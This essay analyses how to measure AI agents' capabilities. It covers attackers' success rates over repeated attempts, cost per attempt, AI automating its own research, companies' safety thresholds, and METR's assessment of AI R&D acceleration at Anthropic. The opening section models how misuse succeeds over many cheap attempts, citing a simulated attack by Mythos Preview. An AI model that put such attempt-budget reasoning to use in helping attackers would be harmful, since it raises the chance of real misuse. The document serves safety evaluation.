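An employer and an attacker can need different success rates from the same agent. The employer wants the work done properly every time, while the attacker may need only one success in ten attempts. The usual 50% and 80% time horizons don't show how long a task the agent could complete for such an attacker. With the slope calculated for Mythos Preview, an agent succeeds 30% of the time on tasks about 2.7 times as long as its 50% horizon and about 14 times as long as its 80% horizon. Someone reading either horizon might conclude that a task of that length was too long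 for the agent, yet at least one of ten independent attempts would almost certainly succeed.

The 97% is an upper estimate because attempts are rarely independent. Suppose the agent always succeeds on 20% of projects of this kind, succeeds half the time on another 20%, and never succeeds on the rest. Its average success rate is still 30%, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is only about 40%. In AISI's simulated attack, though, Mythos Preview finished on some attempts but not others, so failing once on that project didn't mean failing every time. An attacker can also change the instructions or choose another target, which makes the attempts less alike.

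Failed attempts can also make later success less likely. If each failure carried a one-in-five chance that the defender would notice and permanently shut the attacker out, the chance of success within ten attempts would fall from 97% to 68%. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can recognise a success, which is easy when the goal is to open a locked account but much harder when the goal is to design something that nobody has tested.

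The price per attempt determines n, the number of attempts a budget covers. If each attempt costs $200, a budget of $2,000 pays for ten. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is 40%. If the price of the same ability fell fivefold in a year, as in Epoch AI's lower estimate, the same budget would pay for fifty attempts and the chance would rise to 92%. Cost is therefore the better measure here, and tokens are useful mainly for calculating it.

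McFadyen and colleagues' tests are good evidence that larger budgets raise success rates on some tasks. We can be less confident about how much cheap attempts increase real misuse, because that also depends on defenders and on how many people want to try.

### Can agents automate AI research?

The concern behind this question is that AI might speed up its own development so much that dangerous abilities appear before anyone has prepared for them. An agent's time horizon on real research tasks is a reasonable first measure, but it doesn't directly show how much the agent speeds up research. METR points out in its January note that estimating this would also require measuring how long researchers spend instructing the agent, waiting for it, checking its work and doing parts of the job themselves.

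Suppose a researcher gives an agent an eight-hour task, spends an hour instructing it and checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. The average time is:

1 + (1 − p) × 8 hours

If the agent succeeds half the time, the researcher needs five hours on average, so the work goes 1.6 times as fast. At 80%, it goes about three times as fast. If instructing and checking took four hours instead of one, the agent with a 50% success rate would save no time. METR also warns that an agent needing half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer.

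Success on coding tasks doesn't measure another part of research, deciding what is worth trying. A researcher may not learn for two months whether an experiment was a good idea, so an agent can't improve its choice of experiment by running a quick test. One could check this ability by showing an agent old research proposals without their results and asking it to pick the ones that later worked. The proposals would have to be absent from its training data.

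Companies' own figures mostly cover the work with faster feedback. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that Claude succeeded on 76% of its hardest, least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic measured this rate itself. It is much higher than OpenAI's success rates on its researchers' tasks, but the two companies' tasks may differ too much for a fair comparison.

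Output counts are worse measures. Anthropic's engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code per day by the second quarter of 2026, but the company cautions in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity rather than quality.

### What safety policies measure

AI companies publish policies that describe which abilities would require stronger precautions. Anthropic's October 2024 policy defined one of these by human time, with a checkpoint at the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Its higher thresholds for AI research used jobs and speed instead. One was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and another was a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

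The current version, in force since July 2026, also has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI doing that research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

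The other large developers also moved away from task length. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI set its "High" threshold for self-improvement at the equivalent of giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Its "Critical" threshold included producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework had one threshold for substantially faster AI progress, such as twice the 2020–2024 rate, and another for being able to automate, at a comparable cost, the work of any Google team that improves AI. Either company may have revised its thresholds since.

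People still often describe what agents can do in terms of human time. The International AI Safety Report, which a group of experts published in February 2026, described agents as reliably completing some software tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. The half-hour figure refers to reliable success, so it isn't comparable with the much longer 50% horizons from the same period.

A threshold based on the speed of research is closer to the harm than one based on hours. It also doesn't go out of date when agents complete every task in a test. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate and no longer captured improvements. But unless a company trusts its own forecasts, it can detect a change in speed only after progress has sped up. A two-to-eight-hour checkpoint could give an earlier warning.

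### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure this acceleration inside Anthropic by examining the company's unpublished data and interviewing its staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's public findings rest largely on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers models the company hasn't released.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

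METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the current acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considers that number very uncertain.

The public can't check most of METR's reasoning. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. That may be a good reason for the redactions, but outsiders still have to rely on METR's judgment for the claim that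 AI caused most of the change.

Researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, and less by contributing on its own. If AI assistance can double the pace of progress, a test of whether agents can finish long research projects unaided will miss a large part of the effect. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's argument about this risk for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR also thought that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

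Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues that a doubling of progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If each used to contribute half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

She allows for a range of two to three times. Better methods depend on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the supply of computing for experiments hasn't sped up, the amount of research work has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find, so she thinks the required increase today may be about ten times.

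In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Cotra finds it surprising that this agrees with her own estimate. The agreement shouldn't add much confidence, because METR considers the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae, and Cotra's estimate could change a lot under different assumptions about how research works. Her estimate does show why a large gain for individual researchers can produce a much smaller one for the company.

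Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold is less clear than the headline suggests. In its August risk report, Anthropic didn't yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research. Cotra reports that by early November it was telling investors it might "imminently meet" the threshold, and she thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

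Cotra is probably right that the evidence meets the policy's wording, which also counts expected acceleration. But the low end of the measured interval is 1.5, and METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow. Comparing against a faster period would make the ratio smaller. McCandlish said on 5 November that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands.

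Like METR's time horizon, the index also favours tasks that are easy to verify, so it isn't a fully independent check. A better second measure would use research tasks that no program can score and whose results arrive late. The closest test so far is designing new AI evaluations, where the reported results were much less impressive than a doubling of progress would suggest.
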